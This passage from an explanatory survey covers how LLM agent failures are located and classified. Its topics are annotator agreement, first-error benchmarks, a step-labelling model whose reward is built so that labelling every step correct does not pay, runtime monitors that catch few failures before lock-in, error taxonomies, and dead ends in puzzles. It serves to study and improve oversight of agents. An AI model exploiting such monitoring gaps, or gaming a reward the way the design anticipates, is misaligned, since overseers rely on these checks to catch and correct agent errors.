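Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when errors are rare. For *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two people to label 300 short tool-using runs as normal or anomalous. They agreed on 278, or 92.7%, yet kappa was only 0.621. Most runs were normal, so two people who each flagged about 11% of them at random would agree about 81% of the time. The kappa value means that the annotators' agreement closed about 62% of the gap between 81% and perfect agreement.

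Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 for annotators' agreement on whether a run contains an error and 0.73 for agreement on which step contains the first error. If half the runs contained an error, chance agreement on the first question would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.77 would mean the annotators agreed on about 88% of runs. Chance agreement on the second question is much lower because there are many steps to choose from. If it were 5%, a kappa of 0.73 would mean the annotators picked the same step in about 74% of runs.

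Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement of one step the same as a disagreement of twenty. For their time points, Zhao and colleagues use a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, and they report at least 0.94. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.73, both because of the weighting and because the annotators worked from a shared draft.

### How well models find the first error

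Rahman and colleagues used their collection to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. A model reads a complete run and returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. For runs that contain an error, the table shows how often each model identified the first wrong step exactly and how often it came within three steps.

| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Terminal, exact | Terminal, within 3 |
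|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

The best results are 26.8% for software and 32.3% for terminal tasks, which the paper calls computer use. Human annotators also disagree, but far less often. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the much shorter science runs, although only 38 of those runs contained an error. Newer models may do better.

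Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 7.2% on software, largely because it flagged just 31.7% of the runs that contained an error. When it did flag one of these runs, it chose the right step about 23% of the time. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the software runs with errors, but about two in five of all the runs it flagged had no error.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models are much better at detecting whether a run contains an error than at locating it. They measure detection with F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged runs that contain an error) and *recall* (the share of runs with an error that the model flags). The best F1 was 69.9% for software tasks and 88.2% for terminal tasks.

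These scores are less impressive than they look. About 75% of the terminal runs in TRAVERSE contain an error, so a judge that flagged every run would get an F1 of about 86%. On software runs, flagging everything would give about 68%, higher than the scores of five of the six judges. The judges were clearly better than this only on science runs, where the best score was 80.0%, compared with about 54% for flagging everything.

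### Scout

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Scout has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the judges in the table. They started with human-verified labels for 1,904 software and terminal runs. They gave the labels to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote out reasoning that led to them, and trained Scout to imitate this reasoning. They then trained Scout on the same runs by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward.

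The reward needed some care. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the reward were the average of the two, Scout could label every step correct and still earn 0.5. Since most steps are correct, that lazy strategy would be hard to beat. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead. For a run that contains an error, the reward is

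r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where V is 1 if Scout is right that the run contains an error and 0 if it is wrong. For a run without errors, the product R_c × R_i gives way to a score of 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

For example, a run might have 30 steps, 4 of them wrong. If Scout catches 2 of the wrong steps and wrongly flags 2 of the 26 correct ones, R_c is 0.92 and R_i is 0.5, so the reward is about 0.62. Labelling every step correct would earn 0, while labelling them all incorrect would earn 0.3, all of it from the verdict term, but would earn 0 on a run without errors. The verdict term also gives Scout a training signal early on, when it can't yet find any of the wrong steps.

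On 258 test runs kept out of training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger judges. Rahman and colleagues then used Scout to choose among several finished attempts at the same task, picking the one it rated most likely to be correct.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
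| Attempt chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Attempt chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The terminal gain is substantial, although 8.4 percentage points is only seven or eight of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The software gain is small. The best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of those tasks in one attempt, and choosing with Scout added 1.2 points. These results depend only on Scout's overall verdict on each attempt, so they show that it can recognise a good run but don't test whether it finds the right step.

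### Early errors are the hardest to find

TrajAudit, a diagnostic program by Wang, Xie and Huo, works more like a human debugger. It first reads the failed test and guesses what went wrong. It then hides most of the command output in the trajectory, keeping code changes and messages containing words such as "error" or "fail". A model examines this shortened record and can reopen any hidden part.

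TrajAudit found the exact step in 52.0% of the 102 runs in RootSE, against 30.4% for the best earlier methods. These results can't be compared with the scores on TRAVERSE, because RootSE contains only failed runs with exactly one failing test, and TrajAudit is given that test. When it was also given a correct solution, its score fell slightly, to 49.0%. Wang, Xie and Huo suggest that the solution drew attention to code changes and away from earlier mistakes in planning.

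TrajAudit's accuracy depended heavily on where the error was. It was right 54–57% of the time for errors near the middle of a run, depending on the underlying model, but only 19–26% of the time for errors in the first fifth. When it was wrong, it chose too late a step in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps.

An error in the middle of a run is easier to see because it follows correct steps. An early misunderstanding of the task has no correct steps before it to compare with, and may not show up in the code until much later. This is a serious weakness because early errors are common. In the terminal runs of Zhao and colleagues, the median failed run had 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7.

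Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to correct the late bias. Their method gives each step a suspicion score, then raises that score if suspicious later steps rely heavily on the step. They measure this reliance with a language model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text influences the processing of later parts. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method found the decisive step in 47.6% of one set of automatically generated multi-agent runs and 34.5% of a hand-built set. It beat the other methods on both.

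### Catching an error during the run

All these judges read finished runs. Zhao and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the monitor sees only the beginning of a run. They cut 600 runs, half of them failures, at various points to make 2,659 partial records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each record without knowing how the run ended and predicted whether the run had already passed the point of lock-in.

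The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but when given only the name of the task, it caught just 18.2% of the cases it should have caught. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. Recall improved most, from 3% to 22%, for errors in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, because a monitor can hardly detect a broken requirement that it has never seen.

The monitor raised few false alarms, flagging 2–3% of early records from successful runs. But its median lead time was zero steps, and it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in, when they could still be prevented.

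### When a model supplies all the labels

Studies that rely only on a model's labels share these weaknesses, so their error totals can be wrong. In *OpenClawBench*, the reference labels marked 14.8% of test runs as anomalous, while two models not specially trained for this task flagged 41.6% and 49.8% of the same runs, about three times as many. In the software runs in TRAVERSE, Claude Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the runs with errors, so its labels would have given too low a count.

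A judge may also misplace the errors. If it tends to mark a later symptom instead of the error itself, the agent will seem to have worked correctly for longer than it did, and the delay between an error and its first visible sign will seem shorter. The size of this bias depends on the judge and its instructions, so there is no standard correction.

Wang, Wen and colleagues had one copy of Claude label each of their 95 failed runs, with no second annotator. They report that in 72% of the runs, evidence against the agent's mistaken belief appeared before the failure. This is plausible, but a reader who knows how a run ended can easily see a contradiction in a message that was ambiguous at the time. Their count of content-filter crashes is more reliable because it came from a text search, which needs no such judgement.

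Agreement with human labels is a useful check only if the sample contains enough errors. The reference labels in *OpenClawBench* came from a model and matched the final human labels on 280 of 300 runs, or 93.3%. But 275 of the 300 runs were normal, so a program that labelled every run normal would have scored 91.7%. Liu and colleagues also checked 140 runs chosen to include many more anomalies. The model's labels matched the agreed human labels on 128 of these, or 91%, which is much better evidence that the model could recognise an anomaly. Both checks used short tool-using tasks with a fixed list of anomaly types, so they provide little evidence of how well the model would label a 100-step software repair.

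## Sorting errors into types

After locating the errors in a set of runs, an evaluator can sort them into types to find out what needs fixing. Researchers have no standard list of types. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) compared 27 papers and found similar failures in otherwise unrelated evaluations, but research teams classify these failures differently. The main schemes sort errors by the form of the wrong action, the part of the agent that went wrong, the ability the agent lacked, or the cause. With any scheme, evaluators can also separate new errors from those that follow from earlier ones.

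### By the form of the action

Where the rules are known, a program can do the sorting by comparing each action with the state. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, did this for household tasks, such as cleaning a fridge, in two simulators called VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They tested 18 language models, all now old, and divided the errors that arose when a plan ran into four types:

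- *Missing step*: the plan leaves out something that a later action requires, such as opening a box before taking an object out of it.
- *Additional step*: the plan includes an action whose purpose the agent has already achieved, such as opening the box a second time.
- *Wrong order*: the plan contains the necessary actions in the wrong sequence.
- *Affordance error*: the object doesn't allow the action, as when an agent tries to open a carpet.

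"Embodied Agent Interface" counts unreadable plans and invented objects separately from errors in carrying out plans. It puts the overall rate of errors in carrying out plans at 45.2%, including 19.5% for missing steps and 14.2% for additional ones. Many of the missing steps were ones people rarely mention, such as having a seated character stand up before walking.

The mix of error types depended on what the model had to write. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out actions for VirtualHome, 14.4% of its plans had a missing step and 1.3% had an additional one. When it wrote a list of intermediate goals for the same tasks, and a search program turned these into actions, 2.7% had a missing step and 24.6% had an additional one. In BEHAVIOR, missing steps were the most common type in both formats.

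Some types of error also do more harm than others. In the intermediate-goal test, 92.0% of Claude's VirtualHome plans ran to the end, although about a quarter contained an additional step. Most of those additional steps must therefore have been harmless, whereas a missing step generally stops the plan.

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) sorts impossible actions by how much work it takes to correct them. It divides 22 types of error in VirtualHome into four levels. The easiest errors, such as "opening an open door", need no correction because the agent can move on. Others need one extra action or several. The hardest, such as having too many objects on a table, need longer planning and have no single obvious remedy.

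This scheme helped show which errors the model could correct with more detailed feedback. When the feedback indicated only that an action had failed, the model left 553 errors unresolved, 49% of them of the easiest kind. When the feedback also included the cause, 292 errors remained, none of the easiest kind. Apparently the model could not infer that the door was already open, but easily corrected the error when given that information.

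### By part of the agent

The form of an action shows how to repair a plan, but not why the model got it wrong. *AgentDebug*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, instead assigns each error to a part of the agent. The project's code page, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists the types of error in each part:

| Part | Typical errors |
|---|---|
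| Memory | inventing or failing to recall information, such as which places the agent has visited |
| Reflection | misjudging progress or misreading the result of an action |
| Planning | choosing an inefficient plan or ignoring a constraint |
| Action | using the wrong format or parameters, or doing something other than what was planned |
| System | reaching the step limit, or suffering a tool or environment failure |

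These labels work best when the scaffold has separate prompts for remembering, reflecting and planning, because an engineer can then change the prompt that caused the error. Many agents write a single paragraph of reasoning before acting, so labeling one of their errors "memory" is an interpretation of that text.

The AgentDebug software checks every step for errors, picks the one that led to the failure, and gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt. This raised task success by a relative 26% across household, web-shopping and general-assistant tasks, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%. The diagnosis was evidently useful, but the result doesn't show that these five categories work better than others would.

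### By missing ability

*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026) sorts failures by what the agent was unable to do. It analyses about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks and uses three broad categories: action–plan failures, monitoring failures and outcome-evaluation failures. For instance, not noticing a rejected payment would be a monitoring failure, and reporting that a booking is complete without checking would be an outcome-evaluation failure. The paper then links each type of failure to skills such as self-correction, state tracking and following a policy.

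Such labels can be used to train agents. An unrelated system with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), has a model compare an agent's successful and failed runs and list the abilities that distinguish them. It ranks these abilities by how many failures they cover, builds a practice environment for each, and trains the agent in those environments.

One failure is weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability, so comparing failures with successes is sensible. An agent that checks its bookings nine times out of ten has the ability to check but uses it unreliably, which may call for different training than a missing ability would.

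### By cause

Zhao and colleagues also assigned a cause to the decisive error in each of their 1,184 failed terminal runs. They call their three categories epistemic, competence and environment. In an epistemic error, the information needed to avoid the mistake was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it.

| Category | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
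| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Neglecting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Ignoring contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, poorly carried out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
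| | Other | 0.6% |

One of their cases shows how a false premise can make a run fail. An agent using Gemini had to create a shared directory, /srv/shared, and set rules for who could use it. It began its first command with "sudo", a program that runs other commands with administrator rights. The terminal returned "sudo: not found", which means only that the program was unavailable, but the agent concluded that it lacked administrator rights.

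At step 2, the agent tried to create the directory without sudo, though it used sudo on the same line to create a user group. The same message appeared. The agent then decided it wasn't allowed to create /srv/shared at all. It moved to a temporary directory and finally to its own home directory, where it built the shared directory, applied the access rules and checked them. The run failed because the directory was in the wrong place.

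The agent had good evidence against its assumption. The command at step 2 joined its two parts with "&&", which runs the second part only if the first succeeds. The error came from the second part, so the agent had probably just created the directory it thought was forbidden. The agent's home directory was /root, which normally belongs to the administrator, so it probably also had all the permissions it needed.

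Zhao and colleagues classify this as a false premise, but "misreading output" would also fit, because the agent misunderstood an error message. It might even count as missing knowledge, since someone more familiar with terminals would have understood the message. Calling it a misreading would leave the 57.9% unchanged, because both types belong to the same category, but calling it missing knowledge would move the run into the competence category. Enough borderline cases like this one could noticeably shift the split between misuse and incompetence.

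Still, misuse of information was the largest category for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold tested. Its share ranged from 44% to 80% and varied considerably with the scaffold. With Claude Sonnet 4, it was 57% in one scaffold and 80% in another. The models date from 2025, and current models may well make a different mix of errors, especially if they have more information about the tools.

Agents that diagnose faults in large online services show a similar pattern. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) finds three recurring problems: the agent never gathers the decisive evidence, misreads it, or overrides it with unsupported reasoning. In one incident, a faulty disk slowed down other parts of a service. Instead of examining the storage, the agent focused on a component that always produced many warnings. With added safeguards against the known failure types, it extended its search and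 found the faulty machine.

### Root errors and cascade errors

A *cascade error* follows from an earlier error, and any other error is a *root error*. In the sudo case, the agent's belief that it lacked permission was the root error, and building the directory in the wrong place was a cascade error.

Rahman and colleagues made this distinction for 6,967 errors in software and terminal runs. They first wrote a codebook of 88 types in 10 families, based partly on earlier research and partly on reading failed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each full run, in which the wrong steps were already marked, and gave each of those steps a family, a specific type and a root or cascade label. For each step it labeled a cascade, it also identified the earlier step responsible.

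The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Family | Share of all errors | Roots within the family | Share of all root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% | 2% |
| Five smaller families | 9.0% | 57% | 11% |

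Action errors, such as rejected commands and repeated attempts, are the most common type, but about two-thirds of them follow from an earlier error. Many of the bad commands came from a mistaken belief and would probably disappear if that belief were corrected. An engineer who saw only the first column might try to improve the agent's command syntax instead.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning errors are root causes of failure, while action errors are mostly symptoms. Their evidence is strong for reasoning errors but weaker for planning errors, 46% of which were root causes, compared with about 45% of all errors. Action errors were so numerous that they still made up the largest group of root causes.

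The first error in each run better supports their conclusion. Reasoning and planning together accounted for 46% of first errors, compared with 35% of all errors. Action errors accounted for 24% of first errors, compared with 45% of all errors, so a bad command was still the first error in a sizeable minority of runs.

The labelling may exaggerate the contrast. A step contains both a thought and an action, but the judge could give it only one type. The judge may well label a step as a reasoning error when a false belief first appears, then as an action error when the agent acts on the same belief ten steps later. Reasoning would then have a high share of roots partly because of how the judge labels steps.

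*AgentTether* (2026) analyses 83 failed runs from a banking test, looking for the earliest required step that the agent got wrong in each. The benchmark lists the required actions, so this evidence depends less on a judge's reading. In 62 of 78 runs (79%), the wrong step came before the visible symptom, and the median gap was four required steps.

### How far to trust the categories

Rahman and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify the errors. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66 on an error's family, 0.64 on whether it was a root or cascade error, and only 0.30 on its specific type.

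If both judges assigned errors to families at about the rates in the table, they would agree by chance on 28% of errors, and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they chose the same family about 76% of the time. If chance agreement on the specific type were 5%, they would agree on the type of only about a third of errors. Rahman and colleagues therefore draw their conclusions from the families rather than single types. Even the agreement on families may overstate how reliable the labels are, since both judges are Gemini models and could make the same mistakes.

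*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models also had trouble classifying errors in debates between several agents. They could sometimes recognise broad categories, such as a failure to reach consensus, but did especially badly on specific ones, which often required them to trace evidence to a particular turn or decide whether a later reply had repaired a mistake.

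People can agree much more closely when the list is shorter. Potato's *Agent Failure-Mode Taxonomy (MAST)*, a guide to annotation software, describes a scheme with 14 types of failure in three categories and reports agreement of 0.88 between human annotators. The gap between 0.88 and 0.30 could come from the shorter list, the human annotators or the different runs, so it doesn't show that people would agree on 88 types.

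Many disagreements arise because one step fits several types. The codebook used by Rahman and colleagues has a memory error called "retrieval failure", in which the agent fails to retrieve information in its context. It also has a reasoning error called "ignored evidence", in which the agent fails to use information it gathered earlier. A judge would probably struggle to tell them apart reliably. The judge labeled none of the 6,967 errors "retrieval failure", perhaps because it labeled all such cases "ignored evidence". If so, memory is a bigger problem than its 1.2% share of the errors suggests.

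One solution is to let a single answer have more than one label, as *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) does with its six types of planning error. This describes cases like the sudo run more accurately, but the shares can then add up to more than 100%, so they no longer show what fraction of the errors each type makes up.

*AgentRx* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions to separate its categories. An annotator may blame a system failure only if there is an explicit sign of one, such as a timeout, and the main problem was not a badly written request. Each of the paper's 115 failed runs is labeled with one critical step and one category. The questions should make labels more consistent, but the annotator still has to decide which problem was the main one.

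Categories also change meaning from one study to another. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies an agent's repetition of the same step as a control-flow failure, while the codebook of Rahman and colleagues usually classifies it as an action error. Some types hardly apply outside the task that suggested them. *BenchTrace* (2026) includes "navigation loop" among its patterns, which fits an agent exploring a text adventure but not one planning a group holiday.

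Even broad findings may not carry over to another benchmark. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, models left out steps much more often than they put them in the wrong order. *Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (2024) used similar error categories, but wrong order was the most common error for every agent. Its tasks had complex constraints on the sequence of actions, which probably explains the difference.

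Percentages can also have different denominators. Zhao and colleagues count one decisive error per failed run, whereas Rahman and colleagues count every wrong step. *Aegis* (2025) classifies only the first subtask that the agent failed to complete, and leaves out slips that the agent corrected and that did not affect the result. Repeated commands can therefore inflate the share of action errors in Rahman and colleagues' figures, but not in the other two studies.

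### One error under each scheme

Suppose the delivery truck drives from Lyon to Paris, and the environment confirms that it has arrived. On the next turn, the agent tries to load a package that is still in Lyon, although the prompt clearly stated that the truck and the package must be in the same city. The error's type depends on what the agent wrote before it acted.

| Scheme | The agent wrote "the truck is in Lyon" | The agent wrote "the truck can load from any city" |
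|---|---|---|
| Form of the action | missing step (driving back to Lyon) | missing step (driving back to Lyon) |
| Part of the agent | memory | planning |
| Missing ability | state tracking | following a policy |
| Cause | misuse of information: ignoring contrary evidence | misuse of information: neglecting a stated requirement |
| Root or cascade | root | root |

If the prompt had not mentioned the loading rule, the cause in the last column would be missing knowledge, which is a lack of competence. If the environment rejected the action and the agent tried it again for the same reason, the second attempt would be a cascade error in both columns.

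Sorting by form suits large comparisons in puzzles and simulators, because a program can do it consistently and with little effort. Sorting by part is more useful to an engineer who can change the agent's memory and planning prompt separately. Sorting by ability is more useful to someone choosing what to train. Sorting by cause helps a team decide whether the agent needs better checks on its assumptions, a more knowledgeable model or a repaired environment. In each case, it makes sense to start with the root errors, since fixing them may remove many of the others.

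All the schemes except sorting by form depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which is not always available. For example, Rahman and colleagues studied some software runs from OpenHands, a scaffold that records actions and observations but no explicit reasoning. The two versions of the delivery error would look identical in such a record, and an evaluator could safely say only that the agent had left out the drive to Lyon.

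## Telling a recoverable error from an unrecoverable one

Two errors of the same type can do very different amounts of harm. One wrong step in Sokoban may waste two moves, while another makes the level unsolvable. To judge how well an agent deals with its errors, an evaluator first has to know which ones it could still have repaired. A program can determine this exactly for a small puzzle, but for a terminal or a website the answer usually depends on someone's judgement.

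### Checking every move with a solver

A state s is *recoverable* if at least one sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. Otherwise it is a *dead end*. The distance to the goal, d(s), is finite in a recoverable state and infinite in a dead end.

The Sokoban level below is a walled room, four squares wide and two deep, with north at the top.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
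| Row 2 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Row 1 | empty | box | player | storage |

To push the box east, the player must first get to its west side. The shortest solution has six moves: north, west, west, south, east, east.

If the player begins by walking east instead, the distance rises from 6 to 7, so the player will need at least two extra moves. If the player begins by moving west, the box slides into the corner and the distance becomes infinite. Both moves are legal, so a program that checks only the rules would accept both.

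A solver can tell a recoverable error from an unrecoverable one. After each move, it lists every state reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. If the search reaches the goal, the state it started from is recoverable. If it runs out of new states first, that state is a dead end. After the push into the corner, the box can't move and the player can only walk among the other seven squares, so the search ends after seven states.

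Large levels may have too many states for a complete search, and a solver that times out doesn't show whether the level can still be solved. Simple rules can help, such as flagging any box in a corner that isn't a storage square. But this rule misses two boxes side by side against a wall, which are stuck just as permanently, so an evaluator who relied on it would undercount dead ends.

Some puzzles have no dead ends. One is Sliding Puzzle, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used alongside Sokoban to test agents in *PACE*. Tiles slide into an empty space, and the player can undo any move by sliding the tile back. If a move leads from s to s′, then d(s′) is at most d(s) + 1, so no move lengthens the solution by more than 2 moves. An agent that fails such a puzzle has given up or run out of moves. The delivery task has no dead ends either.

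PACE also shows how an agent can enter a dead end without foreseeing it. In one Sokoban level, the agent committed to four moves (left, left, left, up) without looking at the board in between. It miscounted the pushes, and the third move drove a box into a corner. When the agent instead looked again after the risky push, it solved the same level.

Avoiding dead ends is only part of the benefit of looking at the right time. When Li and colleagues let the model choose how many moves to make before each look, its success rate in Sokoban was 3.1 percentage points higher than with the best fixed number. The gain was 15.6 points in Sliding Puzzle, which has no dead ends.

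### The first fatal step

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, train small web agents by having a larger model rewrite their failed runs from the point where they went wrong. To show that a failed run has a definite point of no return, they make four assumptions:

- The agent has a limited number of steps, T.
- The environment is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same state.
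- The run receives one score, success or failure, when it ends.
- The task was solvable within T steps at the start.

Let ν_t be 1 if, after the first t actions of the run, some sequence of at most T − t further actions would succeed, and 0 otherwise. By the last assumption, ν₀ is 1. In a failed run, ν is 0 at the end.

It remains to show that ν can't return from 0 to 1. If success is possible after action t + 1, it was also possible after action t, because the agent could take action t + 1 and continue from there. So ν drops exactly once, and the first fatal step is

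t* = min { t ≥ 1 : ν_t = 0 }.

Just before this step, another action would have kept the task solvable. From this step on, no agent could have completed it, however capable.

The argument needs a step limit, because without one an agent could wander around a website forever and never reach a point of no return. It also assumes determinism, which a live website only approximates. A page refresh might happen to restore an option that had disappeared, so ν could rise again. For that case, Ishmam and Marino suggest replacing ν with the best achievable probability of success and counting the task as lost when that probability falls below a chosen threshold. If a task was impossible from the beginning, the formula returns step 1, even though no better first action existed.

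### How a step limit creates dead ends

An agent with a limit of 12 moves that has used 10 and still needs 3 can't finish, even if every move it has made can be undone. The number of *spare moves* after t actions is

T − t − d(s_t).

A run's slack is the number of moves left minus the fewest needed to reach the goal. It starts at T − d(s₀), where T is the move limit and d(s₀) is the fewest moves needed from the starting state. Each action reduces the slack by the number of moves it wastes. Once the slack falls below zero, the run is in a dead end because the agent can no longer reach the goal within the limit.

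In the following run on the Sokoban board above, the agent has 12 moves. A blocked move counts as a turn.

| Move | Action | Distance to goal | Moves left | Spare moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | east | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | east (wall) | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | west | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | east | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | west | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | east | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | west | 6 | 5 | −1 |
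| 8 | north | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | west | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 10 | west | 3 | 2 | −1 |

After move 10, the agent needs three more moves but has only two left. The first fatal step was move 6, and the four moves after it were the best available. Move 6 was the same step east from the same square as moves 1 and 4, so it was no worse a decision than they were. It was fatal only because earlier wasted moves had used up the spare ones. The first fatal step therefore marks the agent's last chance to succeed, which may come well after its reasoning first went wrong.

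With a limit of 13, the same ten moves would have left enough time to finish. Such dead ends depend on a limit the evaluator chose, so it makes sense to count them separately from boxes stuck in corners. A solver can tell the two apart by checking each state twice, once with the limit and once without.

Whether the limit counts moves or rounds of planning also matters. PACE limits the agent to six rounds of planning in Sokoban, with up to eight moves in each. An agent with one round left may still have time for an eight-move solution, but only if it can plan all eight moves before seeing the result of any of them.

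Web agents seem to lose their last chance to recover late in a run. Ishmam and Marino had two people read 200 failed runs and mark the earliest step after which success within the remaining steps was impossible. The larger model, which had independently chosen a step in each run, picked an earlier step than the human readers in 93% of runs and the same step in the other 7%. One reason is that the model was told to find the earliest step that put the run on the path to failure, which is closer to the original mistake than to the last chance to recover. Another is that a web agent can usually go back a page, so a run may stay solvable until few steps remain.

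The annotators also tried a looser standard, marking the step at which the agent entered a loop that it never left. Compared with these labels, the model chose too early a step in about two-thirds of runs, the exact step in about a quarter, and too late a step in roughly a tenth. Choosing too early a step is safer for training because it only means rewriting some steps unnecessarily, whereas choosing too late a step would leave the unrecoverable error in the training data as an example to copy.

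### Dead ends that exist only in the agent's belief

An agent can also conclude that it is stuck when it isn't. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested systems in which a model answers yes-or-no questions about a picture of the scene, and a conventional planner uses the answers to work out the actions. Before each action, the model checks whether the preconditions for it hold.

In one task with coloured blocks, the next action was to move the orange block, which was at the top of its column. The model gave the wrong answer when asked whether the block was at the top. The rules allow only the top block to move, so the planner rejected a valid action. It could find no other plan, and the episode ended. A solver with the true positions of the blocks would have found a solution.

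The mistaken belief about the orange block stopped the agent from acting, but the opposite mistake can make an agent repeat an illegal action. In a household task, the model judged an open window to be closed, so the planner tried to open it. The environment rejected the action, and the planner would keep trying as long as the model gave the same answer.

When an answer conflicts with what the planner expects, the system questions the model about the whole scene again and makes a new plan. This helps only if the model gives a different answer. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers repeatable, so asking again about the same picture probably often produced the same mistake. Giving the model its earlier answers made little difference.

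These systems solved 46% of the block tasks but only 5% of the household tasks, where much of the scene was out of view. A household episode could require up to 120 answers. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 120 would be correct only about 30% of the time. Merler and colleagues had confirmed that a planner with complete information could solve every household task.

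Agents without a separate planner can make the same kind of mistake. The agent in the sudo case decided that it couldn't create a directory it had probably just created. An evaluator who accepted its reasoning without checking it would record an environmental obstacle, although the goal was still achievable.

### What makes an error decisive

In open-ended tasks, evaluators usually look for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumption that the rest of the run unfolds correctly after the correction.

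This assumption can change which error counts as decisive. Suppose a shopping agent orders the wrong size at step 5 and enters the wrong address at step 9. If the evaluator corrects only one of these steps and keeps the other actions as recorded, the order still has either the wrong size or the wrong address, so neither error is decisive. If the evaluator instead assumes that everything after the corrected step goes correctly, correcting step 5 is enough, so the error at that step is decisive.

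A third possibility is to correct step 5 and let the same agent continue. The agent might enter the right address this time or make a new mistake, so one rerun proves little about the correction. A proper test would need many reruns with the correction and many without it. This is expensive, and an evaluator can't return a live website or a customer's mood to its earlier state.

Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.62 per run. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%). Another 104 (31.4%), about two per run, were still in effect at the end. The remaining 22 (6.6%) were never repaired but had no effect, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used.

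The diagnostic program TRAJDEBUG tries to narrow down the candidates for the decisive error by tracing what happened to each error. It keeps an unrepaired error only if it caused an irreversible change or still affected later steps or the final state. It keeps a repaired error only if the repair used up more than half the run, which the paper calls "budget debt". This is a rough substitute for counting spare moves, since nobody can compute the distance to the goal in such tasks. A language model then chooses the decisive error from those that remain.

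Across seven test sets, the program found the exact step in an average of 34.1% of cases, compared with 31.3% for the best model that only read the run and answered. On software tasks averaging about 120 steps, the program found it in 24.4% of cases. Human annotators also agreed less on these software runs than on shorter customer-service runs.

Showing that a run was still recoverable at some step is easier than showing that it wasn't. Ishmam and Marino had their larger model take over 15 failed runs at the steps it had marked, and it completed 14, so those runs were still recoverable at that point, at least for a stronger agent. The remaining failure doesn't show that the run was unrecoverable, because the model took over at the first step, when the task should still have been solvable.

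### Error, lock-in and the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed terminal run, because an error may happen, become permanent and become visible at different times.

| Point | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | the error that led to the eventual failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | the point after which no correct recovery was observed | about 12 |
| First visible sign | the first output that reveals a problem, if there is one | about 16 |

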